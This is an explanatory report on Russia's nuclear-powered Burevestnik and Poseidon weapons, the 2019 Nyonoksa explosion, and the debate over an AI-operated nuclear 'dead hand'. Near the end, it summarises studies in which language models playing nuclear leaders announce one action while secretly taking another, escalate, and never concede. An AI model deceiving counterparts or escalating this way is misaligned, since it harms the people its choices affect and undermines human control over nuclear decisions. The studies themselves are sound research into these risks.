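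Recalling Poseidon would be harder, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. The torpedo would have to come up from time to time or trail an antenna near the surface. An enemy could also exploit any recall channel by forging an order to stop a genuine retaliation. A government that feared an AI could break into its NC3 might therefore leave the channel out. Even if Burevestnik were successfully recalled, its radioactive reactor would still have to come down somewhere.

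### What Russia has tested

Burevestnik had a poor record before 2025. The US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative counts at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes. American intelligence reported that Russia lost one missile at sea in 2017. An explosion in 2019, probably during the recovery of a test missile, killed at least five people. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, but Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reported that many Western experts were sceptical of the programme.

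There is better evidence for the flight of 21 October 2025. *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that Norway's military intelligence service observed the flight from a distance and confirmed it. Norwegian officials said the missile flew "significantly longer than before", but they gave no distance or duration. The figures of 14,000 kilometres and 15 hours come only from Russia, which released no footage of the flight.

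Outside evidence that the reactor powered the flight is also limited. American aircraft that sample the air for radioactive particles moved to the region around the time of the test, according to tracking data. In The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), the Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen says that, as far as he knows, no monitoring network has detected radiation after the flights from Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia tests the missile. The wind may have carried the particles away from the sensors, so the flight could still have been nuclear-powered. According to TWZ, Hecla and Kemp accept that the flight succeeded and consider it the first sustained flight of any nuclear-powered aircraft.

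Putin then announced that testing was complete and ordered preparations to deploy the missile. But in August 2026 Russia again assembled its usual test fleet at Novaya Zemlya. Satellite images showed a radar plane and two missile-tracking aircraft at the archipelago's airfield. Russia restricted the airspace near the launch site, and support ships took up positions on both sides of the northern island. Iversen thought the ships' first trip was a rehearsal. Cole's survey of the programme, dated 25 November 2026, mentions no flight after October 2025. Russia may have called off the test, or carried it out without anyone reporting it.

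The new preparations make Putin's statement that testing was complete less convincing, but they do not disprove it, because armed forces also test missiles already in service. On 28 October 2026, for example, a Russian submarine in the Sea of Okhotsk fired a Bulava ballistic missile at a test range in the Arkhangelsk region.

There is less evidence for Poseidon than for Burevestnik. In late October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had then run "for a certain period of time". He did not say how far, how fast or how deep it travelled. A few days later he described both weapons as ready for deployment, but in July 2026 Vesti quoted him as saying that Poseidon was in its final stage and that Russia was still working to put it on combat duty. According to Lenta.ru's summary of a report in the newspaper *Izvestia*, specialists expect the first Poseidons to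 be on duty by the end of the 2020s.

The submarines are easier for outsiders to follow. Russia began building the *Khabarovsk* in July 2014. It was due to join the navy in 2020, but the shipyard didn't launch it until November 2025. Russian military blogs reported that it first went to sea on 17 August 2026. At the end of October, Sputnik, a state news agency, quoted the head of a Russian naval support association as saying that it would join the fleet soon. Russia began building a sister submarine, the *Orenburg*, in 2025, and is building a facility in the Pacific for the torpedoes.

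### Do they help against anything other than missile defence?

Interceptors built to stop ballistic missiles would do little against a torpedo or a low-flying cruise missile. TWZ gives the example of a Burevestnik that is launched from the Arctic, flies for many hours, and approaches the United States from the south, where warning systems may be weaker.

Burevestnik would still have to survive ordinary air defences. Hecla and Kemp see nothing in its design that would make it harder to detect on radar than a conventional cruise missile, and its size may make it easier. Satellites might also detect the heat of its booster rockets at launch. William Alberque, a former arms control director at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told TWZ that it would be easy to track by its radiation and, because it is slow, easy to shoot down. Poseidon looks harder to stop. Covert Shores expects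 NATO to struggle against a torpedo moving at 60 knots at a depth of one kilometre, even if it is slower than Russian media report.

Neither weapon helps much against an enemy that can find launchers before they fire. Most analysts assume that Russia will base Burevestnik on land, where an AI could search satellite images for its launchers as it would for other missile launchers. Civilian analysts already follow the Novaya Zemlya test site closely enough to count the aircraft at the airfield. Poseidon's submarines can hide at sea, but Russia plans only a few of them. One of these, the *Khabarovsk*, shares much of its hull design with the Borei-class missile submarines, so sensors that could find one might well find the other.

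Russia could avoid losing the weapons at their bases by launching them before an attack arrived. Hecla and Kemp suggest that it could send Burevestnik into the air during a crisis, much as a state might disperse its mobile launchers. But the missile cannot stay up for very long. Its engine and electronics might not last the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. Covert Shores mentions Skif, a version of Poseidon designed for launch from the seabed. Skif could wait much longer, but it would still need some way to receive an order.

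Both weapons need a system like Perimeter to retaliate after a decapitation strike, as other missiles do. Hecla and Kemp speculate that Burevestnik could serve as something like a dead hand, taking off early and attacking later if the leadership had been killed. If the missile were designed to attack unless recalled, a broken radio link could start a nuclear war. If it were designed to wait for a final order, an enemy could prevent the attack by jamming that order.

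Greater autonomy would not remove this problem, because someone must still decide to launch the weapon, even if it can then steer itself to its target without further contact. Russian commentators have suggested that Burevestnik may be able to change its route in response to enemy defences, and Lemmer considers it an open question whether Poseidon is simply a large torpedo or a more sophisticated autonomous vehicle.

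### Are ordinary missiles already enough?

Russia already has a large retaliatory force. Its navy operates eight Borei submarines and is building two more (Nilsen, 2026, *Nuclear-capable Bulava missile hit target at Cape Kanin*). Each can carry up to 16 Bulava missiles, with a stated range of more than 8,000 kilometres (Cook, 2026, *Putin Test Fires Nuclear-Capable Missile Amid Dispute Over NATO Phone Call*). Eight full submarines would carry 128 missiles, each with several warheads, and Russia also has land-based missiles and bombers. Hecla and Kemp write that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, even as American missile defence grows. On this view, Poseidon and Burevestnik threaten the United States with destruction that Russia could already inflict.

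The argument for Poseidon and Burevestnik is that they insure Russia against an unexpected advance in US missile defence. If the United States learned to stop most ballistic missiles, Russia's silos, mobile launchers and Borei submarines would all lose much of their value at once. Poseidon, a torpedo, would be unaffected, and the United States would have to build a separate defence against it along its coasts. Such weapons take a long time to develop. Russian media date the Burevestnik programme to 2001, and the *Khabarovsk* was still undergoing trials twelve years after construction began.

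This argument is stronger for Poseidon than for Burevestnik. Russia already has conventional cruise missiles that fly low and approach from unexpected directions. Burevestnik can take longer detours, but it faces the same air defences when it arrives. Poseidon would travel underwater all the way to its target, unlike Russia's other long-range nuclear weapons. It would be much less useful as insurance if an AI improved missile defence and submarine hunting at the same time.

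Russia may have had other reasons for building them. Hecla and Kemp call Burevestnik a "prestige weapon", intended partly to frighten. They also think its technology could lead to surveillance aircraft that stay in the air for weeks. TWZ suggests the missile may be a pet project of Putin's.

### Could Russia use them to strike first?

Russian commentators describe Burevestnik as a "revenge" weapon. Hecla and Kemp point out that it could also circle at low altitude, hidden in radar clutter, and strike at a preset time, which would be useful in a first strike. A few missiles might hit radars or command posts just before a larger attack. Chris Spedding, who analysed Burevestnik for a British think tank, told Scientific American that its vulnerability to air defences limits it to surprise attacks, which would probably start a world war.

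Poseidon is less suited to a disarming strike. The official quoted by Sputnik named groups of ships and coastal infrastructure as Poseidon's targets. It could destroy submarines in port, but submarines already at sea would survive an attack on their base. It also could not reach missile silos far inland.

Launching Burevestnik as a precaution is risky because the missile could also be used in a first strike. Russia might launch it during a crisis to keep it safe and to warn the United States against attacking. The United States might see the launch as the start of an attack, and would have to decide how to respond without knowing where the missile was going or when it would arrive.

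## What did the 2019 Nyonoksa explosion show about nuclear-powered weapons?

A nuclear-powered weapon can kill people in peacetime. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a navy missile range near Nyonoksa, a village on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and released radioactive gas. The United States blames the reactor of a Burevestnik missile, while Russian officials have described a much simpler power source. The accident is relevant to Wohlstetter's requirement that a retaliatory force operate safely in peacetime.

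### 8 August 2019, hour by hour

The explosion happened at about 9 a.m. Moscow time, on a barge or platform offshore. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* takes the time from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests recorded the event at one seismic station and three infrasound stations. According to the American account, the people on the barge were recovering a Burevestnik that had crashed in an earlier test.

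Radioactive gas reached Severodvinsk, a city of about 190,000 people some 30 kilometres away, around three hours later. At noon six monitors there showed between 0.45 and 1.78 microsieverts (a unit of radiation dose) per hour, according to NPO Typhoon's *Bulletin on the Radiation Situation in Russia in August 2019* (2019). The city's normal level is about 0.11 microsieverts per hour. The city's civil defence chief reported a slightly higher peak of 2 microsieverts per hour, which lasted about half an hour. By 14:30 the level was stable again.

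Two civilian helicopters flew six injured people to an airport at Arkhangelsk, the regional capital. In Meduza's *‘There's no danger. Get to work.’* (2019), a member of the local rescue service, who was off duty that day and heard about the response from colleagues, says that nobody warned the helicopter crews about radiation. She says the service had a mobile laboratory with decontamination equipment, but senior officials had sent it to Severodvinsk to take measurements, so the rescuers at the airport could only wash the victims with water.

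Three of the injured went to a hospital that had radiation detectors and protective suits. The other three reached Arkhangelsk's regional hospital at about 16:35, more than seven hours after the explosion. Gershkovich and Sauer (2019) report in *Russian Doctors Say They Weren’t Warned Patients Were Nuclear Accident Victims* that they arrived naked and wrapped in plastic bags. A doctor there told Meduza that the escorts said the patients had already been decontaminated. Radiation specialists arrived while surgeons were operating, found beta radiation too strong for their instruments to measure, and ran out of the room.

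The next day soldiers began cleaning the hospital. Agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, and security officers deleted the hospital's records of the incident. Two of the three patients reportedly died on the way to the airport for a flight to Moscow. Gershkovich and Sauer could not reach anyone who had treated the patients, but five hospital workers gave them identical accounts. The doctor who spoke to Meduza had been in the operating room.

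Specialists in Moscow later found caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission, in one doctor's body. They suggested that he had eaten crabs from Fukushima. The regional government examined 110 people who had given first aid and reported no effects from radiation, according to 7x7's *Roshydromet named the reason for the increase in the background radiation* (2019).

Five of the dead worked for Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Some accounts add two defence ministry personnel, which would make seven.

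### What officials said and withdrew

The defence ministry first reported two deaths during a test of a liquid-fuelled engine and said that radiation levels were normal. Severodvinsk's administration posted a notice about the radiation spike on its website but soon removed it. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom acknowledged the deaths of its employees and said they had been working on an "isotope power source" for the engine. On 13 August, Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, confirmed that radiation in Severodvinsk had risen to between 4 and 16 times normal (TASS, *Radiation in Severodvinsk after test site accident notably exceeded background rate*, 2019). Officials also announced an evacuation of Nyonoksa and then denied having ordered one.

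### A reactor or a radioactive battery?

An isotope power source is a kind of battery that uses heat from the decay of a radioactive material, without a chain reaction. Russia has used such batteries in Arctic lighthouses.

This explanation was plausible at first. According to a University of Vienna analysis, 100 kilograms of cobalt-60 would supply about 2 megawatts of heat, and such a source might be easier to build than a miniature reactor. Russian officials also had not handed out iodine tablets, which they might have done after a reactor accident.

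Roshydromet undermined the battery explanation on 26 August, when it listed the isotopes it had found in the air at Severodvinsk: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. When uranium nuclei split in a reactor, some of the fragments are short-lived forms of krypton and xenon. These gases can escape from a damaged reactor, and they soon decay into the isotopes on Roshydromet's list. A battery would not have produced those isotopes. In The Barents Observer's *Isotopes composition proves a reactor was involved in Nenoksa accident, expert says* (2019), Nils Bøhmer, a Norwegian nuclear safety expert, called them proof of a reactor.

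The isotopes also show roughly when the chain reaction happened. Barium-139 has a half-life of 83 minutes, so only a few millionths of it remain after a day. Even barium-140, the longest-lived of the four, has a half-life of 12.8 days, so all four would have vanished long before August 2019 if the reactor had last run in early 2018. The gas therefore came from a new chain reaction on or just before 8 August, not from a leak in an old reactor core.

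In October 2019, the American government told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile (DiNanno, 2019, *General Debate Statement*). The missile had been on the bed of the White Sea since a failed test early in 2018. DiNanno, the State Department official who gave the statement, later told The Washington Times (2019) that the explosion was a criticality accident, meaning an uncontrolled chain reaction.

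The isotopes support the American claim about a chain reaction, but they cannot identify the weapon, because Poseidon also has a reactor and Russia might have been deliberately running a new reactor on the barge. Meduza's *New Russian government data on August 8 explosion* (2019) notes that American officials offered only indirect evidence for Burevestnik, including a satellite image of what looked like its launcher at the test range. The Moscow Times' *What We Know About Russia’s Mysterious Rocket Explosion So Far* (2019) quotes an official at the nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, whose engineers designed Burevestnik's engine, as saying after the accident that the institute was working on small reactors. A reactor was almost certainly involved, and Burevestnik is the most likely weapon. The claim that the missile came from the seabed depends mainly on American intelligence.

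Hecla has suggested that the reactor restarted as the crew raised it. He and Kemp note in their study that moisture can disturb the chain reaction in a reactor cooled directly by air. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, so seawater in the core might have contributed to a restart. Damage to the reactor's controls is another possible cause.

The chain reaction may not have caused all the injuries. Boris Zhuykov of the Russian Academy of Sciences told Meduza that something outside the reactor may have exploded and that the victims may then have received a dose of radiation. Some patients had broken hips and spines, so there was a violent blast. But a chain reaction can kill without a blast. In 1999, workers at Tokaimura in Japan accidentally started a chain reaction in a uranium solution, and two of them died from the radiation.

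Because Roshydromet reported only isotopes that form from escaping gases, Meduza concluded that the reactor's body had probably remained intact and that the doctor's caesium came from elsewhere. That conclusion is weak because the samples came from a city 30 kilometres away, and heavier particles could have settled on the patients, who had been beside the reactor. Greenpeace also objected that Roshydromet had not published the isotopes' concentrations or listed other isotopes that such accidents usually release.

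### The silent monitoring stations

Data from the CTBTO's radiation stations might have settled the question sooner, but the stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data on 10 August, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The CTBTO pays for the Russian stations, but Russia's defence ministry runs them, according to DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019).

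Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried the gas. In the simulation, the gas reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August. All three stations went silent on the day the gas was due or the day before. Bilibino fits this pattern less well, because it is in far eastern Siberia, beyond the edge of the simulated map.

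Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems. According to The Moscow Times (2019), Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia shared the data voluntarily and that the accident was not the CTBTO's concern. Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000, but it has not come into force. Daryl Kimball, an American arms control advocate, thought Russia probably wanted to hide details of the engine, and said this was not a legitimate reason to withhold data.

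By 20 August Bilibino and another station, Peleduy, were working again and sending their missing data, according to TASS. Zerbo's announcement did not mention Dubna, Kirov or Zalesovo. Hecla and Kemp treat the shutdowns as deliberate, and the timing makes that likely, but no one has published direct proof. If Russia was trying to hide the reactor, its own weather service revealed evidence of it a few days later.

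### How harmful is the gas from a normal flight?

The gas that passed over Severodvinsk was probably harmless to people there. Half an hour at 2 microsieverts per hour gives a dose of 1 microsievert, whereas an X-ray examination of the digestive system gives about 3,300 microsieverts. Norway's radiation authority (DSA) said in *No health impact after the brief radioactive spike in Arkhangelsk* (2019) that such a short spike could affect health only if it exceeded 1,000 times the normal level.

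Burevestnik would also release radioactive gas when it worked as intended. Hecla and Kemp estimate that its reactor would produce more than about 5 terabecquerels (TBq) of radioactive gas for each megawatt-hour of heat. One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. At 4.3 megawatts, the 15-hour flight that Russia claimed would produce:

5 TBq per megawatt-hour × 4.3 megawatts × 15 hours ≈ 320 TBq

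That assumes substantial shielding around the reactor. Without shielding, the study's highest estimate is about 47 TBq per megawatt-hour, or roughly 3,000 TBq for the flight. Most of this gas forms outside the missile, when neutrons escape from the reactor and strike argon in the surrounding air. Very little comes out of the engine, so even a sealed reactor that kept air away from its fuel would leave a radioactive trail.

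A release of 320 TBq would be less harmful than it sounds. An hour after the gas forms, at least 95 percent of its radioactivity comes from argon-41, whose radioactivity halves every 1.8 hours. Much of it would decay during the flight, so the air would never contain more than about 56 TBq of it at once. Argon is also chemically inert and does not build up in the body or the soil.

For a rough estimate of the dose, suppose the 320 TBq spread evenly along a 14,000-kilometre route, in a band of air one kilometre wide and 100 metres deep. By the standard conversion for argon-41, someone who stood in that air for an hour would receive about 0.05 microsieverts. People in Severodvinsk receive that much from normal background radiation in half an hour. An unshielded reactor would raise the dose about tenfold, and a missile that circled over the same place would add to it on each pass.

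The greater danger comes from material that Hecla and Kemp did not try to measure. They think most of the gases produced by fission would leak from the fuel. Hot, compressed air could also wear away parts of the reactor and carry radioactive particles out of the engine. NPR's report on the study, *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Michigan Public), warns of a potentially enormous risk to people near the test site. Lewis, the nonproliferation expert, calls the missile "an environmental nightmare" there. No one has published measurements of these emissions, so the size of the risk is unknown.

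### From the test stand to the seabed

A nuclear-powered missile can release radioactive material before it flies. Hecla and Kemp write that engineers had mixed success keeping the exhaust clean during American ground tests in the Cold War.

An accident at launch should release less radiation than one later in the flight, because a reactor that has never run contains uranium but almost no fission products. Burevestnik may have booster rockets partly to carry it away from the launch crew before the reactor starts. Lewis still doubts that loading the missile safely would be easy. In flight, moisture, debris or changes in air density could disturb the chain reaction, though the evidence for this is engineering analysis, not a known accident.

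Every test flight ends with a used reactor coming down. After 15 hours at cruising power, the reactor would contain about three grams of fission products, whereas a large nuclear power station produces roughly a tonne a year. A crash would therefore contaminate a much smaller area than a power station disaster, but could give anyone near the wreck a dangerous dose of radiation.

There is only weak evidence that a Burevestnik crash has contaminated a wide area. Hecla and Kemp mention that some people link the missile to a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that crossed Europe in 2017. Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia* describes a more convincing explanation, in which the ruthenium escaped while a Russian plant was processing spent nuclear fuel to make a radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy.

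Recovery is the only stage with a well-documented fatal accident, if the American account of Nyonoksa is right. Russia could leave a sunken missile where it is, but a foreign navy might then find it. The most plausible uranium fuel in Hecla and Kemp's study is 95 percent enriched, enough for nuclear weapons. Recovery can also leave hazards behind. A month after the explosion, regional authorities reported finding potentially dangerous objects in the area but said there was no threat to residents (Reuters' *'Potentially Dangerous' Objects Found in Northern Russia After Accident* (2019)).

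The same missile is the only known evidence about how such a reactor fares after a long time in the sea. By the American account, it lay there for well over a year before the explosion. This is weak evidence about Skif, the proposed seabed version of Poseidon, because engineers would design Skif to wait underwater, whereas the missile was a wreck. But if Russia ever wanted to service or remove a Skif, a crew would have to raise it.

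### Who bears the risk?

Almost all the known harm fell on Russians. The people on the barge faced the greatest danger, and secrecy then put hospital staff at risk too. The doctors did not know that the patients needed thorough washing. Yuri Dubrova, a radiation specialist at the University of Leicester, told Gershkovich and Sauer that this could have prevented the doctors' exposure to caesium.

There is little sign that the accident affected other countries. Norway found traces of radioactive iodine between 9 and 12 August, but it detects radioactive iodine six to eight times a year and usually does not learn the source, according to DSA's *Tiny amounts of radioactive iodine in air measured in Finnmark* (2019).

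People abroad would face more danger if a missile on a long test flight went off course and crashed in their country. Hecla and Kemp warn that a government might shoot down a test missile to protect its population, which could lead to unintended escalation.

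## What is the American proposal for an AI dead hand, and what do its critics say?

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) that the United States might need an AI system that could order nuclear retaliation. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond to an attack. They mentioned AI weapons only in passing, but a state that feared a rival's AI could face a similar problem if that AI helped the rival attack with less warning.

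Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct American forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin say the system would go well beyond Perimeter because it would assess the incoming threat itself and choose the response accordingly.

The name "dead hand" is a little misleading, because the system could act while the president was alive and in contact with the military, if there was no time to ask. Field pointed out in *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. It resembles launch on warning, with a machine making the president's choice.

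Lowther and McGiffin do not say whether the president could cancel a response, whether their system would run all the time or only in a crisis, or what level of certainty a launch would require. They also describe the AI's role inconsistently. In one passage it "detects, decides, and directs", while in another they suggest that AI is best suited to helping people detect an attack and pick a planned response. They conclude that their main concern is the shrinking time for a decision, and that the United States might choose a different solution.

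### Is there less time than before?

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to about 30 minutes from a Soviet silo, or 15 minutes from a submarine. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They also worry that radar might miss stealthy cruise missiles, which could destroy parts of the NC3 network before a larger attack.

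In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied that the new Russian weapons change very little. O'Brien points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle makes its target harder to predict, but is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives leaders more time. Poseidon cannot reach inland bases such as Offutt in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War, and O'Brien doubts that this threat has grown since.

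The six-minute figure also applies only to an attack from close range. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so a ship or submarine would have to approach the American coast before firing. Such an attack could hit Washington with very little warning, but most of the country's missile silos are much farther inland.

### Must the president decide within minutes?

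Lowther and McGiffin fear that a president could not make a considered decision in six minutes at most, with confusing reports arriving through a damaged network. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a state with a secure second-strike capability can tolerate shorter warning because it can always retaliate later. The United States has this capability as long as its missile submarines can hide at sea.

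Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means the enemy has already struck. But an automated launch would not stop missiles already in the air, though it would save American missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos. It could save lives only by deterring the attack, and an enemy who cannot find American submarines already has to expect devastating retaliation.

The case for speed would be stronger if submarines became easy to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI able to locate submarines or mobile launchers reliably could make states doubt their ability to retaliate. An American president would then depend more on launching silo missiles before they were hit. Shanahan does not think automation would solve this problem, because he expects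 that combining such surveillance with automated decisions or launches would give states even more reason to strike first in a crisis.

### Are the alternatives worse?

Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives to automation:

- **Riding out an attack.** The United States could put its land-based missiles on trucks and trains, so that more would survive. This would require a radical change to a modernization plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years. The country would also have to accept many deaths and might lose its leaders.
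- **Pre-emptive attack.** The president could order a nuclear strike when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing one. They admit that this conflicts with American values.
- **Threatening rivals with equally short warning.** The United States could place missiles near Russia and China to push them towards arms control. If one of them refused to negotiate, an arms race could follow.

Their argument is weakest on the first of these. They discuss the cost and difficulty of making land-based missiles mobile but say almost nothing about the missile submarines the United States already keeps at sea. They also concede that every option, including AI, carries "significant risk and uncertainty", but never show that automation would carry less.

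Submarines do not solve decapitation, since someone still has to order them to fire. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, backup communications and letters of last resort like Britain's. The letters might require changes to American launch procedures, since British crews, unlike American ones, can fire without a code from shore. The United States could also make the president's next aircraft refuellable in flight, which would give a president who had escaped Washington extra hours to decide. These measures address decapitation without relying on a machine to determine whether an attack is real.

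### Could a machine recognise a nuclear attack?

Developers usually train AI on large numbers of examples, but no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another. Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge the difficulty, noting that a computer mastered the board game Go by learning from repeated attempts, which a nuclear war would not allow.

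O'Brien adds that a Go player can always see the whole board. Before a war, an enemy might feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting began, it might destroy satellites and communication links that served both conventional and nuclear forces. An automated system would then have to work out whether missing data meant the start of a nuclear attack or only damage from a conventional battle. If its designers made it cautious enough to ignore such gaps, it might respond no faster than a person.

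AI has improved greatly since O'Brien wrote, and a modern system would probably handle ambiguous reports much better than he expected. But there are still no real nuclear attacks to test it on. Even a very capable system could reach the wrong conclusion if an enemy controlled the data it received.

A human supervisor might not catch the mistake, because people often trust automated systems too much. Field describes an experiment in which pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator, they believed it anyway and later recalled supporting evidence that had never existed.

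### Are automated threats more believable?

A government might also want an automated launch system to make its threats more convincing. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to make credible because carrying them out could be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up some ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

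Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in Britain with two samples of the public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Both versions say that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

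In the two public surveys, each participant saw only one version of the threat. The MPs saw both, in random order, because there were so few of them. The table compares responses to the automated threat with responses to the one under Putin's control.

| Participants | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Expected risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
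| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The first survey also stated that a computer would make the final decision. Of those who read about the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. The second survey left out that statement, which may be why it found no clear difference in willingness to defy Putin.

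The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, puts their average estimate of the chance of a launch at 39.1 percent for the automated threat and 38.5 percent for the non-automated one. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

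A real government would also have to convince its enemy that the system existed and was switched on. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a state might bluff, since it could gain some of the benefit without the danger. They call the effects "meaningful but modest".

The experiments are only indirect evidence about guaranteed retaliation, because they tested a threat made to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is easier to believe. A potential attacker is more likely to doubt that the victim will have any weapons left or a way to order their use, and automation could help only with giving the order. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike capabilities, partly because states that feel secure have less reason to automate.

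### How do language models behave in nuclear crises?

Researchers have also tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, choose in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced a planned action and secretly chose their actual one, which could differ. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one without notifying the opponent.

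The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made concessions or withdrew. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. When games had a deadline, Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent to a third, while GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 75 percent.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a widely reported figure that the models turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Payne describes strategic nuclear attacks as rare, so this figure probably includes more limited nuclear use. Every game also produced a winner, which may have discouraged the models from compromising.

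A much larger experiment found less willingness to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked each version of a question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose to use them in less than 2 percent of answers.

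Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation questions, and on 24 percent they chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. They chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear strategies.

This inconsistency matters for the American proposal, which would also have an AI choose from a fixed list of responses. If the system might respond differently to the same attack each time, a president could not be confident of having decided the response in advance. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that makes models' answers more random, and engineers building a launch system could choose a more predictable one. But greater predictability would not make the answers right. Gemini, the most consistent model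 on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

Neither experiment shows how a purpose-built launch system would behave. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their models could not ask for more information or negotiate. Developers have since released newer models. The experiments are more useful as evidence about AI advisers or for exploring theories of escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* recommends the second use.

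### AI that advises and AI that launches

Many critics of automated launch support using AI to analyse intelligence. O'Brien gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the United States photographed a Soviet cargo ship at a nuclear storage site in the Arctic and later photographed the same ship unloading in Cuba. Together the pictures were strong evidence that nuclear warheads had reached the island, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the crisis. Software that linked the pictures sooner could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba.

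Shanahan thinks that AI used in this way is harder to control than AI that launches weapons. Governments can forbid automated launch, but an error in one AI system could spread through several others before reaching a president, who might not know that AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. If a faulty system convinced a president that missiles were on their way, a human would still make the final decision, but the result could be the same as an automated launch.

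In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but the United States was already considering something close to it. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes March 2025 testimony by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, about opportunities for bringing AI into "the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton said AI would speed up human decisions and that a person would remain "in the loop".

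### What have governments promised?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not legally binding, and in August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still described the commitment as informal.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI, but Shanahan notes that a draft American declaration on military AI contained similar language. The final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

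American law also favours human control. Hays quotes a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The system that Lowther and McGiffin describe would be hard to reconcile with that principle, because the president would act beforehand and the machine would carry out the response. But the section is a statement of policy, and Congress could change it.

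Russia's position is less clear. In January 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had made no public commitment comparable to those of the other four powers. In August Jensen and colleagues listed Russia, along with India and Pakistan, among seven nuclear states that have promised human control "in some form", citing a fact sheet that the Arms Control Association last reviewed in July. The two accounts may differ over what counts as a commitment, or Russia may have said something new between January and August. Any such promise would be hard to reconcile with General Khalin's statement that Perimeter has an automatic mode.

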